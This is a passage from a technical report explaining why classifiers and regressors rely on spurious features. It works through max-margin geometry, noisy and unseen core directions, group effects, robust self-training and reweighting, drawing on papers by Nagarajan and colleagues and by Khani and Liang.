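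The image experiments avoid this problem by pairing every picture with every value of the spurious feature. For the two-class MNIST task, Nagarajan and colleagues took 30,000 digits and added a second image channel that was either blank or uniformly bright. Each digit appeared once with the channel agreeing with its label and once with it disagreeing, which made a balanced control set of 60,000 points. Adding 270,000 repeats from the half where the channel agreed produced a skewed set of 330,000, in which agreeing points outnumbered disagreeing ones 10 to 1. They trained a fully connected network on each set.

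The CIFAR-10 experiment used the coloured lines from the earlier ResNet experiment, with one line pattern for each of the ten classes. Combining each of 5,000 photographs with all ten patterns gave a control set of 50,000 images, in which the pattern carries no information about the class. Adding 405,000 copies of the images whose pattern matched their class brought the total to 455,000. The paper gives the ratio of matching to non-matching images as 10 to 1, but its counts come to 410,000 and 45,000, or about 9 to 1. Overall accuracy was low because the network saw only 5,000 different photographs.

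The tests varied both the correlation and the strength of the spurious feature, so they could reveal a reliance that causes no errors at the training strength. On both tasks, the network trained on the skewed set lost more accuracy than the one trained on the control set. Too little training can't explain the difference. Over the same number of epochs, the skewed sets provide 5.5 times as many updates as the control sets on MNIST and 9.1 times as many on CIFAR-10, and in the linear theory more updates reduce reliance on the spurious feature.

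The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained on the control set also changed when the lines changed, even though that set had neither skew. A linear classifier trained by full-batch gradient descent from zero would have kept the weight on a balanced two-valued feature at exactly zero throughout, because the two groups' contributions to its gradient cancel at every step. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that the remaining sensitivity comes from causes specific to how neural networks train and learn representations.

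## When removing a spurious feature lowers accuracy

Deleting the background from images stops a classifier from relying on it, but often lowers test accuracy, which is odd if the background was irrelevant.

People often confuse two explanations for the drop in accuracy. The older one is that the core feature is noisy. The other is that the core features determine the label exactly, but the training examples leave some of the weights undetermined, and using the spurious feature happens to give better values for those weights than leaving it out. More training data helps with the second problem but not the first. A Stanford AI Lab blog post lists a third possibility, which is that removing the spurious feature also damages other features. For example, erasing signs of gender from a photograph of a weightlifter may also erase the barbell.

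### When the core feature is noisy

Suppose the shape of an animal gives a reading of x_core = y + noise, with a standard deviation of 1, and the background gives x_sp = y + separate noise, with a standard deviation of 2. Both noises are Gaussian, and cows and camels are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the animal is a cow are

2·x_core/1² + 2·x_sp/2²

so the best weight on each feature is proportional to 1 divided by its noise variance. The background gets a quarter of the weight of the shape.

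With w_core = 1 and w_sp = 1/4, the margin of a new point has a mean of 1.25 and a variance of 1 + 4/16 = 1.25. The classifier is correct when the margin is positive, which happens 86.8% of the time. A classifier that uses only the shape has a mean margin of 1 and a variance of 1, and is correct 84.1% of the time. Deleting the background therefore lowers accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, and no training method can recover this loss using the shape alone.

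If the correlation flips at test time, so that x_sp = −y + noise, the average margin falls to 0.75 with the same variance, and accuracy falls to 74.9%. The classifier that uses both features still has the higher average accuracy if the correlation flips for fewer than about 23% of animals.

The benefit of the background disappears quickly as the core noise shrinks. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the background gets a sixteenth of the shape's weight. Accuracy is 98.0% with both features and 97.7% with the shape alone. Flipping the background lowers the accuracy with both features to 96.6%. In the limit of no core noise, the best weight on the background is zero.

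This mechanism is very different from those in the earlier sections. The two Gaussian classes overlap, so a large sample has no separating classifier and therefore no max-margin classifier. Rescaling the background changes its weight but not its contribution to the output. More training data only brings the weights closer to the 4:1 ratio, because that ratio is optimal for the training distribution.

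### The same noise can harm groups unequally

*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) studies how noise in the core features affects different groups of people. The groups are defined by attributes such as race or sex, not by whether a spurious feature agrees with the label. The paper assumes unlimited data and uses linear regression, so the target is a number instead of a class. The target depends only on the core features, but the predictor receives those features with the same amount of noise added for every person.

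In the paper's example, the target equals a single core feature z, which could be a student's knowledge of a subject. Two thirds of the students belong to a group where z has mean 1 and variance 0.5, and one third to a group where z has mean 4 and variance 1. (The paper's text reverses the group sizes, but its results fit only the sizes given here.) The predictor's input is an exam score x, which is z plus noise of variance 1.

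Least squares shrinks the slope when the input is noisy, because part of the variation in the scores is meaningless. Here z has an overall variance of 8/3, and the slope is (8/3)/(8/3 + 1) = 8/11. The fitted line is

prediction = (8/11)·x + 6/11

Removing the spurious feature pulls every student's prediction towards the overall mean of 2. On average, predictions are 0.55 too low for students in the higher-scoring group and 0.27 too high for the other group.

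Adding group membership g as a second input, with g = 1 for the higher-scoring group, changes the fit to

prediction = 0.4·x + 1.8·g + 0.6

The average prediction is now correct in each group, and the mean squared error falls from 0.73 to 0.40 overall, from 0.90 to 0.52 in the higher-scoring group, and from 0.64 to 0.34 in the other. Removing g would therefore make predictions less accurate on average in both groups. But with g, two students with the same knowledge get predictions that differ by 1.8 on average if they belong to different groups.

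Group membership has no effect on the target once z is known, so its weight comes entirely from the noise. If the noise variance is σ², the weight on g is 3σ²/(2/3 + σ²), which is 0.04 when σ² is 0.01 and zero when there is no noise. Leaving out a core feature has the same effect as measuring it with infinite noise.

More generally, Khani and Liang prove that if a predictor does not use g, its average error differs between the groups in proportion to the difference between their means. The difference in squared error depends on the groups' variances and on their sizes, which puts a smaller group at a disadvantage if the means differ.

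They checked this on data about crime rates in 1,994 US communities, the grades of 20,798 law students and the grades of 649 secondary school students. As they added noise, the weight on group membership rose wherever the groups had different means. In the law data, 86% of the students were white, and noise widened the gap in squared error between racial groups when the predictor had no access to race. When they divided the same students by sex, the groups had similar means and the added noise made little difference. The original features were already imperfect, so the experiments show only the effect of additional noise.

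Using group membership, g, also causes a problem later if the groups come to have the same average. Suppose we add each new batch of data to the training set. A predictor without g immediately treats the groups equally on the new population, but in a predictor with g, the difference in treatment shrinks only in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of new batches per old batch.

### Nothing is noisy, but some directions are missing

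In a second paper, Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, remove the noise altogether. An input has d core features, written as a vector z, and both the target and the spurious feature are exact linear functions of them:

y = θ·z and s = β·z

Deleting the spurious feature loses no information, because everything it contains is already in z. The training set has fewer than d examples, so many weight vectors fit it exactly. Khani and Liang assume that training returns the one with the minimum norm.

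They compare a core model, which uses only z, with a full model, which uses both z and s. Their smallest example has two core features and one training example:

- true weights θ = (2, 2), so y = 2z₁ + 2z₂
- spurious feature β = (1, α), so s = z₁ + αz₂
- training example z = (1, 0), which gives s = 1 and y = 2

The second core feature is zero in the only training example, so the data don't constrain its weight. The core model fits the example with weights (2, 0), which have a squared norm of 4. The full model can fit it by giving z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which reduces the squared norm to 2.

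On a new input, the full model predicts z₁ + s. Substituting the formula for s turns this into

2z₁ + αz₂

The full model therefore acts as if it had given the unseen feature a weight of α, while the core model gives it 0. The correct weight is 2. If α is between 0 and 4, it is closer to 2 than 0 is, so deleting s increases the error. If α is negative or greater than 4, deleting s reduces the error. The training example cannot be used to determine which case applies.

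This model differs from the classification results in two ways. First, it must match a numerical target exactly, so no points have more margin than they need. Second, its spurious feature is a function of the core features, whereas the third condition for an easy task requires them to be independent given the label. Nagarajan and colleagues, who describe this work as concurrent with theirs, identify that dependence as the main difference between the two models. In both models, the spurious feature gets weight because it allows a smaller-norm fit to the training data.

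### Deriving the spurious weight

With more examples and features, it helps to split each vector into a seen part, which lies in the span of the training inputs, and an unseen part, which is orthogonal to that span. We write the two parts of θ as θ_seen and θ_unseen, and those of β as β_seen and β_unseen.

The core model's weights are θ_seen. The minimum-norm solution has no weight in unseen directions, because any such weight would increase the norm without changing the training predictions.

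For the full model, first fix the spurious weight w_sp. The core weights then have to produce what remains of the target, y − w_sp·s = (θ − w_sp·β)·z, and the cheapest way to do so is

w_core = θ_seen − w_sp·β_seen

The total squared norm is ‖θ_seen − w_sp·β_seen‖² + w_sp². Setting its derivative with respect to w_sp to zero gives

w_sp = (θ_seen · β_seen) / (1 + ‖β_seen‖²)

In the example above, θ_seen = (2, 0) and β_seen = (1, 0), so w_sp = 2/2 = 1. The weight is zero only if the target and the spurious feature are unrelated in the directions that the training data cover. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* also links spurious weight to a preference for small norms. In its model, linear regression learns a spurious correlation when the norm is penalized, but not otherwise.

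Replacing s by β·z shows how the full model treats an ordinary new input. Its effective weights are

θ_seen + w_sp·β_unseen

Both models match the true weights exactly in the seen directions. In the unseen directions, the true weights are θ_unseen, while the core model uses zero and the full model uses w_sp·β_unseen.

### The condition for removal to increase the error

Proposition 1 of the paper compares the two models on any test distribution. Let Σ be the matrix of average products of the core features at test time, so that Σ₂₃ is the average of z₂·z₃. This is the covariance matrix if the features have mean zero. The core model's mean squared error is θ_unseen·Σθ_unseen. The full model's has the same form, with θ_unseen − w_sp·β_unseen in place of θ_unseen. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

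w_sp² · (β_unseen·Σβ_unseen) − 2·w_sp · (θ_unseen·Σβ_unseen)

Removing the spurious feature increases the error exactly when this difference is negative. That requires two things:

- w_sp has the same sign as θ_unseen·Σβ_unseen
- |w_sp| < 2·|θ_unseen·Σβ_unseen| / (β_unseen·Σβ_unseen)

The first condition means that the spurious feature is related to the target in the same way, positively or negatively, in the unseen directions as in the seen ones. The second limits how large the weight can be. The ideal spurious weight for the test distribution is

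w* = (θ_unseen·Σβ_unseen) / (β_unseen·Σβ_unseen)

and the two conditions together say that w_sp lies strictly between 0 and 2w*. In other words, removal hurts if the weight found in training is closer to the ideal one than zero is. But training sets w_sp using only the seen directions, while w* depends only on the unseen ones and the test inputs.

### An example with three features

With θ = (2, 2, 2), β = (1, 2, −2) and the single training example z = (1, 0, 0), the spurious weight is again 1. The core model's effective weights are (2, 0, 0), and the full model's are (2, 2, −2). The full model gets the second weight exactly right, but its third weight is −2 when it should be 2.

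On a new input, the core model's prediction is too low by 2z₂ + 2z₃ and the full model's by 4z₃. The mean squared errors are

- core model: 4Σ₂₂ + 8Σ₂₃ + 4Σ₃₃
- full model: 16Σ₃₃

The full model has the smaller error, so that removing s hurts, exactly when

3Σ₃₃ < Σ₂₂ + 2Σ₂₃

Proposition 1 gives the same answer, since the full model's error minus the core model's is 12Σ₃₃ − 4Σ₂₂ − 8Σ₂₃. If the two unseen features are uncorrelated and both have a variance of 1, removing the spurious feature lowers the error from 16 to 8. In a group where the second feature has a variance of 4 instead, removing the spurious feature raises the error from 16 to 20.

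The paper gives a different condition for removal to reduce the error, 2Σ₂₃ + 3Σ₂₂ ≤ Σ₃₃. This can't be right, because it fails in the case where both variances are 1 and removal halves the error. The proposition itself is correct, but the text before it swaps the two features, so removal is wrongly said to help groups with high variance on the second feature. The Stanford AI Lab's post repeats this mistake.

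### Disjoint features are not enough

Removing the spurious feature s can increase error even when s and the target depend on entirely different core features. Corollary 1 applies to any θ and β that are not multiples of each other, provided there are at least four core features and fewer than d − 1 training examples. For any such θ and β, one can construct a training set and two test sets such that removing s increases the error on one test set and reduces it on the other.

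For example, let θ = (1, 0, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 0, 1), so that no core feature affects both y and s. The only training example is z = (1, 1, 0, 0), with y = 1 and s = 1. The first two features occur together, so the data cannot show which one matters for the target, and the formula gives w_sp = 1/3. Now compare two test inputs:

- On (0, 0, 1, 1), the target is 1. The core model predicts 0 and the full model 1/3, so removal hurts.
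- On (0, 0, 1, −1), the target is again 1. The core model predicts 0 and the full model −1/3, so removal helps.

In training, y and s had the same sign. The spurious feature helps on test inputs where their signs also match in the unseen features and hurts where their signs are opposite.

Disjoint features guarantee that removing s never increases the error if the core features at test time are also uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variances. Because θ·β = 0, the seen and unseen parts of θ·β must cancel, so if y and s are positively related in the seen directions, they are negatively related in the unseen ones. The first condition of Proposition 1 therefore fails, which gives the guarantee. Real features are rarely uncorrelated, so the guarantee has limited practical use.

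If β is a multiple of θ, the spurious feature is a rescaled copy of the target, so removing it never reduces the error on any test set.

### Balanced data is not enough

Collecting a balanced dataset, another common precaution, makes the spurious feature s statistically independent of the target, but it doesn't determine whether removing s increases or reduces the error. Corollary 2 shows that both outcomes are possible for any list of targets and any list of spurious values not proportional to it, depending on the choice of core features, even when the same two lists are used in training and at test time.

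Balance fails because the spurious weight depends on the core features as well. Take four training inputs at right angles to one another. The targets are +1, −1, +1 and −1, and the spurious values are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so s agrees with y in exactly half of the examples. When the inputs are at right angles, the formula for the spurious weight becomes

w_sp = (Σ sᵢyᵢ/‖zᵢ‖²) / (1 + Σ sᵢ²/‖zᵢ‖²)

where Σ is now an ordinary sum over the examples. If all four inputs have the same length, the numerator is zero. But suppose the two inputs where s agrees with y have length 1 and the other two have length 2. The numerator is then 2 − 1/2 = 1.5, the denominator is 3.5, and w_sp is about 0.43.

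Here the examples that agree with the spurious feature have smaller norms, so they need larger weights to reach the same target. This is the regression counterpart of a geometric skew, and it arises even when the groups have equal numbers of examples. Whether the resulting weight helps or hurts at test time again depends on the unseen directions.

### Removing one of two spurious features

With several spurious features, removing one can increase the weight on another. In an example by Khani and Liang, the true weights are (2, 2, 2) and the training example is z = (1, 0, 0). The two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃, both equal 1 in training. The minimum-norm solution gives z₁, s₁ and s₂ a weight of 2/3 each. Without s₂, the weights on z₁ and s₁ must add up to the target of 2, so each rises to 1.

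| Spurious features used | Weight on s₁ | Effective weights on z | Error per unit of z₂ | Error per unit of z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ and s₂ | 2/3 | (2, −2, −2) | 4 | 4 |
| s₁ only | 1 | (2, −3, 0) | 5 | 2 |
| neither | 0 | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |

Removing s₂ raises accuracy for groups that vary mostly in the third core feature and lowers it for groups that vary mostly in the second. Removing both spurious features is best for every group in this example, but removing only one lowers accuracy for some groups compared with removing neither.

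The effect of removing one spurious feature, s₂, on the weight of another, s₁, depends on their overlap in the seen directions. The paper's general formula for the weight on s₁ subtracts a term proportional to this overlap times the weight on s₂. When the weight on s₂ is positive, removing s₂ raises the weight on s₁ if the overlap is positive and lowers it if the overlap is negative.

### Average error and sensitivity to the spurious feature

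The average error measures performance on ordinary inputs, where s equals β·z. Khani and Liang define the robust error for cases where somebody changes s and leaves everything else alone, for instance by altering its recorded value. It is the average over inputs of the error at the worst allowed value of s. For the core model, the robust error equals the average error because the model never uses s.

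They prove that the full model's robust error is never lower than the core model's, provided the allowed range of s is wide enough. For any input, the full model makes the same prediction as the core model when s takes the value computed from the seen part of z. The worst value of s gives an error at least as large. Removing s therefore never increases the robust error, even where it increases the average error.

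With enough training data to cover every direction, the models with and without the spurious feature s both predict ordinary inputs exactly, so removing s doesn't lower accuracy. But the full model still gives s a weight of (θ·β)/(1 + ‖β‖²), which is generally not zero. With θ = (2, 2) and β = (1, 1), the weight is 4/3, so changing s alone by 1 changes the prediction by 4/3.

Larger models trained for other tasks can also lose accuracy when they are trained to rely less on spurious features. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reduced this reliance in preference learning, where a model learns which of two answers people prefer, by adding tied pairs to the training data. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.2% on the training distribution but rose from 71.0% to 81.1% on data where the spurious features carried no information. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), fine-tuning two vision-language models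 on more examples of spurious correlations improved their accuracy on new kinds of spurious correlation but reduced it on ordinary images. Neither result shows whether missing information or unseen directions caused the drop in accuracy.

### Digits, celebrities and toxic comments

Khani and Liang tested their predictions on three datasets, using small labelled training sets so that many directions would remain unseen.

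The first, Double-MNIST, puts two handwritten digits side by side. The task is to name the left digit, and the spurious feature is the label of the right digit, which matches the left in 90% of cases. The second uses celebrity photographs from CelebA. The task is to predict whether a person is wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature is whether they are wearing earrings. Among people wearing earrings, those wearing lipstick outnumber those without it by almost five to one. For each dataset, Khani and Liang trained a two-layer network on 1,000 labelled examples and averaged the results over 50 runs.

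| Group | Share of data | Full model | Core model | Core model with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: all | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Digits: same label | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Digits: different labels | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| CelebA: all | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| CelebA: neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| CelebA: earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
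| CelebA: lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| CelebA: both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points on the digits and 1 point on CelebA. These small averages conceal large changes within groups. People wearing only earrings gained 25.8 points, and people wearing both earrings and lipstick lost 10.9. (The paper's introduction gives the extremes as +30% and −7%, which its table does not support.)

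The full models were also very sensitive to the spurious feature. Their accuracy was 47.3% on the digits and 66.7% on CelebA when that feature took its worst value for each input.

In these two experiments, removing the spurious feature meant deleting an extra number appended to the image. The earrings stayed in the photograph and the right digit stayed in the picture, so the core model could still use them. It probably did so on the digits, where its accuracy was 94.8% when the labels matched and 64.1% when they differed. Its robustness to the appended number is therefore not evidence that it is robust to changes in the image itself. Khani and Liang also tuned a multiplier for the appended earrings variable. As the worked examples of geometric skew showed, scaling up a feature lets a model get the same effect from a smaller weight, so the full model's reliance on earrings partly reflects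 the choice of multiplier.

The third dataset consists of Wikipedia comments that human raters labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious features are 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", which are replaced with a placeholder in the core model's input. With 500 labelled comments, removing the terms reduced average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. For comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on non-toxic comments but fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Removing the terms also narrowed the largest gap in accuracy between them, from 70.1 to 28.4 points on toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points on non-toxic ones.

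The noiseless theory fits the comments less well than the images. Khani and Liang found that some comments are toxic only in relation to a particular identity, so deleting the identity term may remove information that the rest of the comment doesn't contain. They also found biased labels, such as a comment labeled "toxic" for stating that a user is gay. Reproducing these labels raises a model's test accuracy, so part of the measured drop in accuracy may not be a real loss.

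Two further results support the explanation based on unseen directions. On the digits, the gap between the core and full models shrank as the training set grew, as expected if extra examples cover more directions. On CelebA, a model given both hair colour and earrings had an accuracy of 37.0% on people wearing only earrings. Removing hair colour reduced this to 33.3% and increased the overall loss from the worst value of the earrings variable from 15.4 to 16.8 points. These changes are small, but they are in the direction the theory predicts for overlapping spurious features.

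### Robust self-training

Khani and Liang propose a way to delete the spurious feature without losing average accuracy, using unlabelled examples, which are often cheap to collect. The method is a form of robust self-training and has three steps:

1. Train the full model on the labelled examples, with the spurious feature included.
2. Use it to predict targets for a large set of unlabelled examples, for which both z and s are available.
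3. Train a new model without s on the labelled examples and these predicted targets together.

In the linear setting, the new model learns the weights θ_seen + w_sp·β_unseen if the unlabelled examples cover all d directions. These are the full model's effective weights, so the two models make the same prediction on every ordinary input. But the new model has no weight on s, so changing s alone cannot change its predictions.

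Self-training therefore also copies the full model's mistakes. In the three-feature example, the new model's weights would be (2, 2, −2), and the third is wrong by 4. If the full model does worse than the core model on some group, the new model does too. Self-training restores average accuracy when removing the spurious feature has lowered it, but reduces accuracy when removing the feature has raised it.

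The experiments, which used up to 50,000 unlabelled examples, only partly follow this prediction. On the digits, self-training recovered the full model's average accuracy of 92.7%, but accuracy on pairs with different labels dropped from the core model's 64.1% to 56.7%, close to the full model's 53.4%. On CelebA, self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept nearly all of the core model's gain for people wearing only earrings. The linear theory predicts that accuracy for this group would fall back to 33.3%, and Khani and Liang report the discrepancy without explaining it. On the toxic comments, average accuracy rose only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Khani and Liang attribute this to the biased labels and to comments whose toxicity depends on the deleted term, which unlabelled comments cannot restore.

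## What happens when the simplifying assumptions are dropped

A noisy core feature violates the first of the five conditions for an easy task. In their appendix, Nagarajan and colleagues give four small examples, each violating one of the other conditions. The max-margin classifier fails in all four. One example involves no spurious feature, and the other three are versions of geometric skew.

### Core values that move at test time

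Suppose an animal is a cow if its core value is at least −0.5 and a camel otherwise. The training set has only clear cases, with cows at +2 and +3 and camels at −2 and −3. The max-margin classifier puts its boundary halfway between the nearest cow and the nearest camel, at zero. At test time something partly hides every animal, so cows have a core value of −0.4 and camels −0.6. The classifier labels all of them camels, so it gets every cow wrong.

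The background plays no part in this. Every boundary between −2 and +2 fits the training data, and nothing in the data favours −0.5. A different training method would not help. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) prove in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no algorithm can guarantee good linear classification on new distributions if the core features can take values there that they never took in training. If there is a gap between the classes, many different true boundaries could have produced the same training set. Linear regression doesn't need the core features to stay within their training values, because numerical targets on one range of inputs can determine the weights, which then apply everywhere.

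### Shape and background that fit together

In the example that breaks the third condition, independence given the label, the core and spurious values add up to 1 for every cow and −1 for every camel. Each class therefore lies on a line, and the max-margin boundary runs parallel to both lines, so it gives the two features the same weight.

With B = 0.8, a cow has core and spurious values of (0.2, 0.8) or (1.8, −0.8), and a camel has the same values with the signs reversed. Shape alone still separates the classes, but a classifier that uses only shape needs a core weight of 5 to give the animals with core values of ±0.2 a margin of 1. The weights w_core = w_sp = 1 give every animal that margin with a norm of 1.41. However, a cow with a core value of 0.2 on the other background has a margin of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the classifier mislabels it.

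This is a geometric skew with κ = 1/9. The theorem's lower bound on B·w_sp is 0.67, and the true value is 0.8. Unusually, the minority group doesn't have to be small. If half the cows and half the camels are on each background, the background has no correlation with the label, yet the constraints and the solution stay the same. Half the animals have a weak shape, and if backgrounds are chosen at random at test time, half of those are on the wrong background, so the classifier gets 25% of the test set wrong. Checking only whether the background predicts the label would not reveal the problem in the training set or the test set.

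### Many weak spurious features

A photograph usually has more than one irrelevant detail that is slightly more common in one class. Suppose there are D such details, each either +1 or −1 and independent of the others given the label. Each matches the label slightly more than half the time, while the core feature always equals the label.

The setting is a noise-free version of one in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). That paper also found that an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits gives weight even to pixels that correlate very weakly with the label.

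Let each detail agree with the label with a probability above 1/2 + c/2. Nagarajan and colleagues state that, for large enough D, the max-margin classifier satisfies

‖w_sp‖ / w_core ≥ c√D / 2

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training points. The relative weight on the details therefore grows at least as fast as the square root of their number.

The proof has two steps:

1. Give every detail the weight 1/√D, which makes a weight vector of length 1. On average it contributes at least c√D to a point's margin. The random variation around that average has a size of about 1 however large D is, and Hoeffding's inequality (a bound on how far a sum of independent terms strays from its mean) limits the worst shortfall among n points to √(2 ln(n/δ)). Once this is less than half the average, every training point has a margin of at least c√D/2 from the details alone.
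2. The core feature adds the same amount to every point's margin, so it doesn't affect which weights on the details are best. If the best weights of length 1 on the details achieve a margin of M, the classifier has to maximise α + M·√(1 − α²), where α is the core weight and the total length is 1. The maximum is where the details get M times the weight of the core feature.

The first step requires D ≥ (8/c²)·ln(n/δ). The condition printed in the paper, D ≥ √(2 ln(n/δ))/(2c), is much weaker and cannot be right. For c = 0.1, a million training points and δ = 1%, it would require only 31 details. A majority vote of 31 such details is wrong on more than a quarter of the points, and no other weighting of them is likely to separate a million points either. If none does, M is not positive, and the max-margin classifier gives the details no weight. The corrected condition requires about 14,700 details,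 and their combined weight is then at least six times the core weight.

So the details get no weight until some combination of them separates the whole training set. That combination then behaves like a single spurious feature with an empty minority group, as in the four-point dataset after the last exception is removed. This can also be seen as an example of the preference for large-scale features that Holstege and colleagues describe. With 14,700 details at c = 0.1, each detail has a variance of 1, the same as the core feature, but the variance along their equally weighted sum is about 148.

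Nagarajan and colleagues added a second channel to the images in the two-class MNIST task. Each pixel in this channel was either 0 or 0.1, and matched the label with probability 0.55 in one training environment and 0.60 in the other. Accuracy fell to 0 at test time, when every pixel in this channel was set to disagree with the label.

The proposition doesn't strictly cover this experiment, because it requires more than 784 pixels at c = 0.1. In the 0.55 environment, a simple count of the pixels would misclassify about 0.2% of images, so the minority group there is tiny but not empty. The test also reverses the correlation and makes it much stronger. In training, the agreeing pixels outnumber the disagreeing ones by about 78 or 157 on average, depending on the environment, while at test time all 784 disagree. A milder reversal might have left some accuracy.

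### Core and spurious features in the same coordinate

The fifth condition keeps the two features in separate coordinates. Suppose instead that the input is

(x_core, x_core + x_sp)

with x_core = y and x_sp equal to +0.5 or −0.5, regardless of the label. For a cow the second coordinate is 0.5 or 1.5, and for a camel it is −0.5 or −1.5. Its sign always gives the label, so it's a second, less tidy copy of the core feature.

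A max-margin classifier uses both copies, because splitting the work between them takes a smaller norm. The solution puts 0.8 on the first coordinate and 0.4 on the second, with a norm of 0.89, where the first coordinate alone would need a norm of 1. Written in terms of the original features, the output is

1.2·x_core + 0.4·x_sp

The spurious feature has acquired a weight even though it is uncorrelated with the label. This weight does no harm at the feature's training values, where the margin is always at least 1. But if x_sp reaches −3 or lower at test time, the classifier no longer labels a cow correctly.

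Nagarajan and colleagues treat this as a special case of their theorem, in which the whole second coordinate is the spurious feature and no training point contradicts it. The comparison is sound, but the theorem's lower bound gives no guarantee here because the second coordinate's smallest magnitude is only 0.5. The exact solution for the four-point dataset without exceptions does apply, and with B = 0.5 it gives the same weights of 0.8 and 0.4.

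"Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" gives a practical example that resembles a camera glitch. Every CIFAR-10 training image, whatever its class, had a vertical line added to the middle of its third colour channel. A ResNet trained on all ten classes lost at least 27 percentage points of accuracy when the line was made brighter at test time. The three colour channels of a photograph are nearly copies of one another, so the third channel contains the picture as well as the line. Any weight the network puts on the picture in that channel also multiplies the line.

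The picture in that channel had only a ninth of its original contrast, because Nagarajan and colleagues had added 4 to every pixel value and divided by 9 to leave room for bright lines. The network still relied on the channel enough for the line to matter. Gaussian noise at test time did not cause a similar failure, and they suggest this is because random noise doesn't line up with the learned weights as a line can. Training with a vertical line in half the images and a horizontal line in the other half made the network more robust.

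As a control, the researchers erased the original picture from the third channel and left only the line. This gave the line its own coordinates, as the fifth condition requires, and changing its brightness no longer affected accuracy. This is good evidence that mixing the line with the picture caused the drop in accuracy.

Neural networks can learn background features even when these occupy separate coordinates from the core features, though. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) analyses two-layer ReLU networks on data where the core features determine the label, and the background features are independent of the label and orthogonal to the core features. The network learns the background features anyway, and fails when they shift. Each hidden unit comes to respond mostly to one class, so its weight updates come mostly from that class's images, and the background features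 in those images accumulate in the weights. In a linear network the contributions from the two classes cancel, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the background weights stay close to zero.

### Colour that is independent of the label

In another experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, the spurious feature was much harder to spot. They took photographs of cats and dogs, set the red channel to zero, and split a single-channel copy of each photograph between the blue and green channels. Bluish images had 95% of the brightness in the blue channel and 5% in the green, and greenish images had the reverse. They assigned the colours at random, regardless of label, and made about 20 of the 18,000 training images (0.1%) greenish. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points when all the test images were greenish.

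Colour doesn't predict whether the animal is a cat or a dog, so this doesn't look like a spurious correlation. To find one, add and subtract the two channels. The sum (blue plus green) is the original photograph whatever the colour, so it can serve as the core feature. The difference (blue minus green) is 0.9 times the photograph in a bluish image and −0.9 times the photograph in a greenish one. (The paper gives these factors as twice as large, which doesn't match its own recipe for the colours.)

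If a set of pixel weights separates cats from dogs in the original photographs, applying it to the difference gives a number whose sign matches the label in the bluish images and contradicts it in the greenish ones. This number is a spurious feature that agrees with the label in 99.9% of the images, so the task is now a geometric skew with a tiny minority, except that the feature takes many values instead of two.

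A linear classifier trained only on bluish images fails on greenish ones because recolouring an image shrinks its score but not the intercept. The classifier's smallest-norm weights on the two channels are in the ratio 95 to 5. Before the intercept is added, about 55% of a bluish image's score comes from the sum of the channels and 45% from the difference. Recolouring the image green reverses the sign of the second part, which leaves only about 10% of the score. If dogs score about 5 and cats about 3, with an intercept of −4, then the greenish versions score about 0.5 and 0.3, and the classifier labels all of them cats. Adding twenty greenish training images rules out this exact solution, but the classifier can fit so few images without learning much about greenish images in general.

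Nagarajan and colleagues also trained with 1% and 10% greenish images, and the failure diminished at 10%. They note that this hidden correlation needs a much smaller minority group than an ordinary link between colour and label. They attribute this to the spurious number being small, since it has to separate cats from dogs, which is much harder than separating colours. By the geometric skew theorem, a weaker spurious feature is worth using only if the exceptions are easier to fit. Hidden directions like this one may be among the correlations that group labels miss in the standard benchmarks Nguyen and colleagues examined.

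In a version with MNIST digits, every training digit was brighter in the first of two channels, and every test digit appeared only in the second. Accuracy fell, even though the training data had no minority group. Control networks, which the cats-and-dogs experiment lacked, were trained on digits with equal brightness in both channels and were robust to the same change. Training on two environments, one with brighter first channels and one with brighter second channels, also made the network relatively robust.

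## Which interventions remove which mechanism

Several mechanisms can put weight on the background, so a remedy that works on one dataset may do nothing on another. The worked example of geometric skew is a convenient test case. Majority animals have core and spurious values (1, 2) and minority animals have (4, −2), after each input is multiplied by its label. The max-margin weights (w_core, w_sp) are (0.4, 0.3), and they mislabel a majority animal that changes background. Suppose 90% of the animals belong to the majority. The calculations on this example are this report's own, since the papers below do not analyse it.

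### Reweighting changes the path, not the destination

People usually reweight a loss to give a rare group as much total influence as a common one, but reweighting, like duplicating points, doesn't change the max-margin problem. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) notes that gradient descent on separable data under the logistic or exponential loss therefore converges to the same direction for any positive weights.

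Giving the groups equal total weight still removes a statistical skew, as oversampling the exceptions does. In the example with a geometric skew, equal weights only postpone the problem. The vectors (1, 2) and (4, −2) are at right angles, so each group's margin grows independently of the other's. Under the exponential loss, starting from zero and with very small steps,

majority margin = ln(1 + 5·S_maj·t)

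minority margin = ln(1 + 20·S_min·t)

where S_maj and S_min are the groups' shares of the total weight. The classifier's weights follow from the margins: w_core is a fifth of their sum, and w_sp is 0.4 times the majority margin minus 0.1 times the minority margin. The table gives w_sp/w_core.

| t | No reweighting | Equal total weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 10⁴ | 0.80 | 0.67 |
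| 10⁸ | 0.78 | 0.71 |
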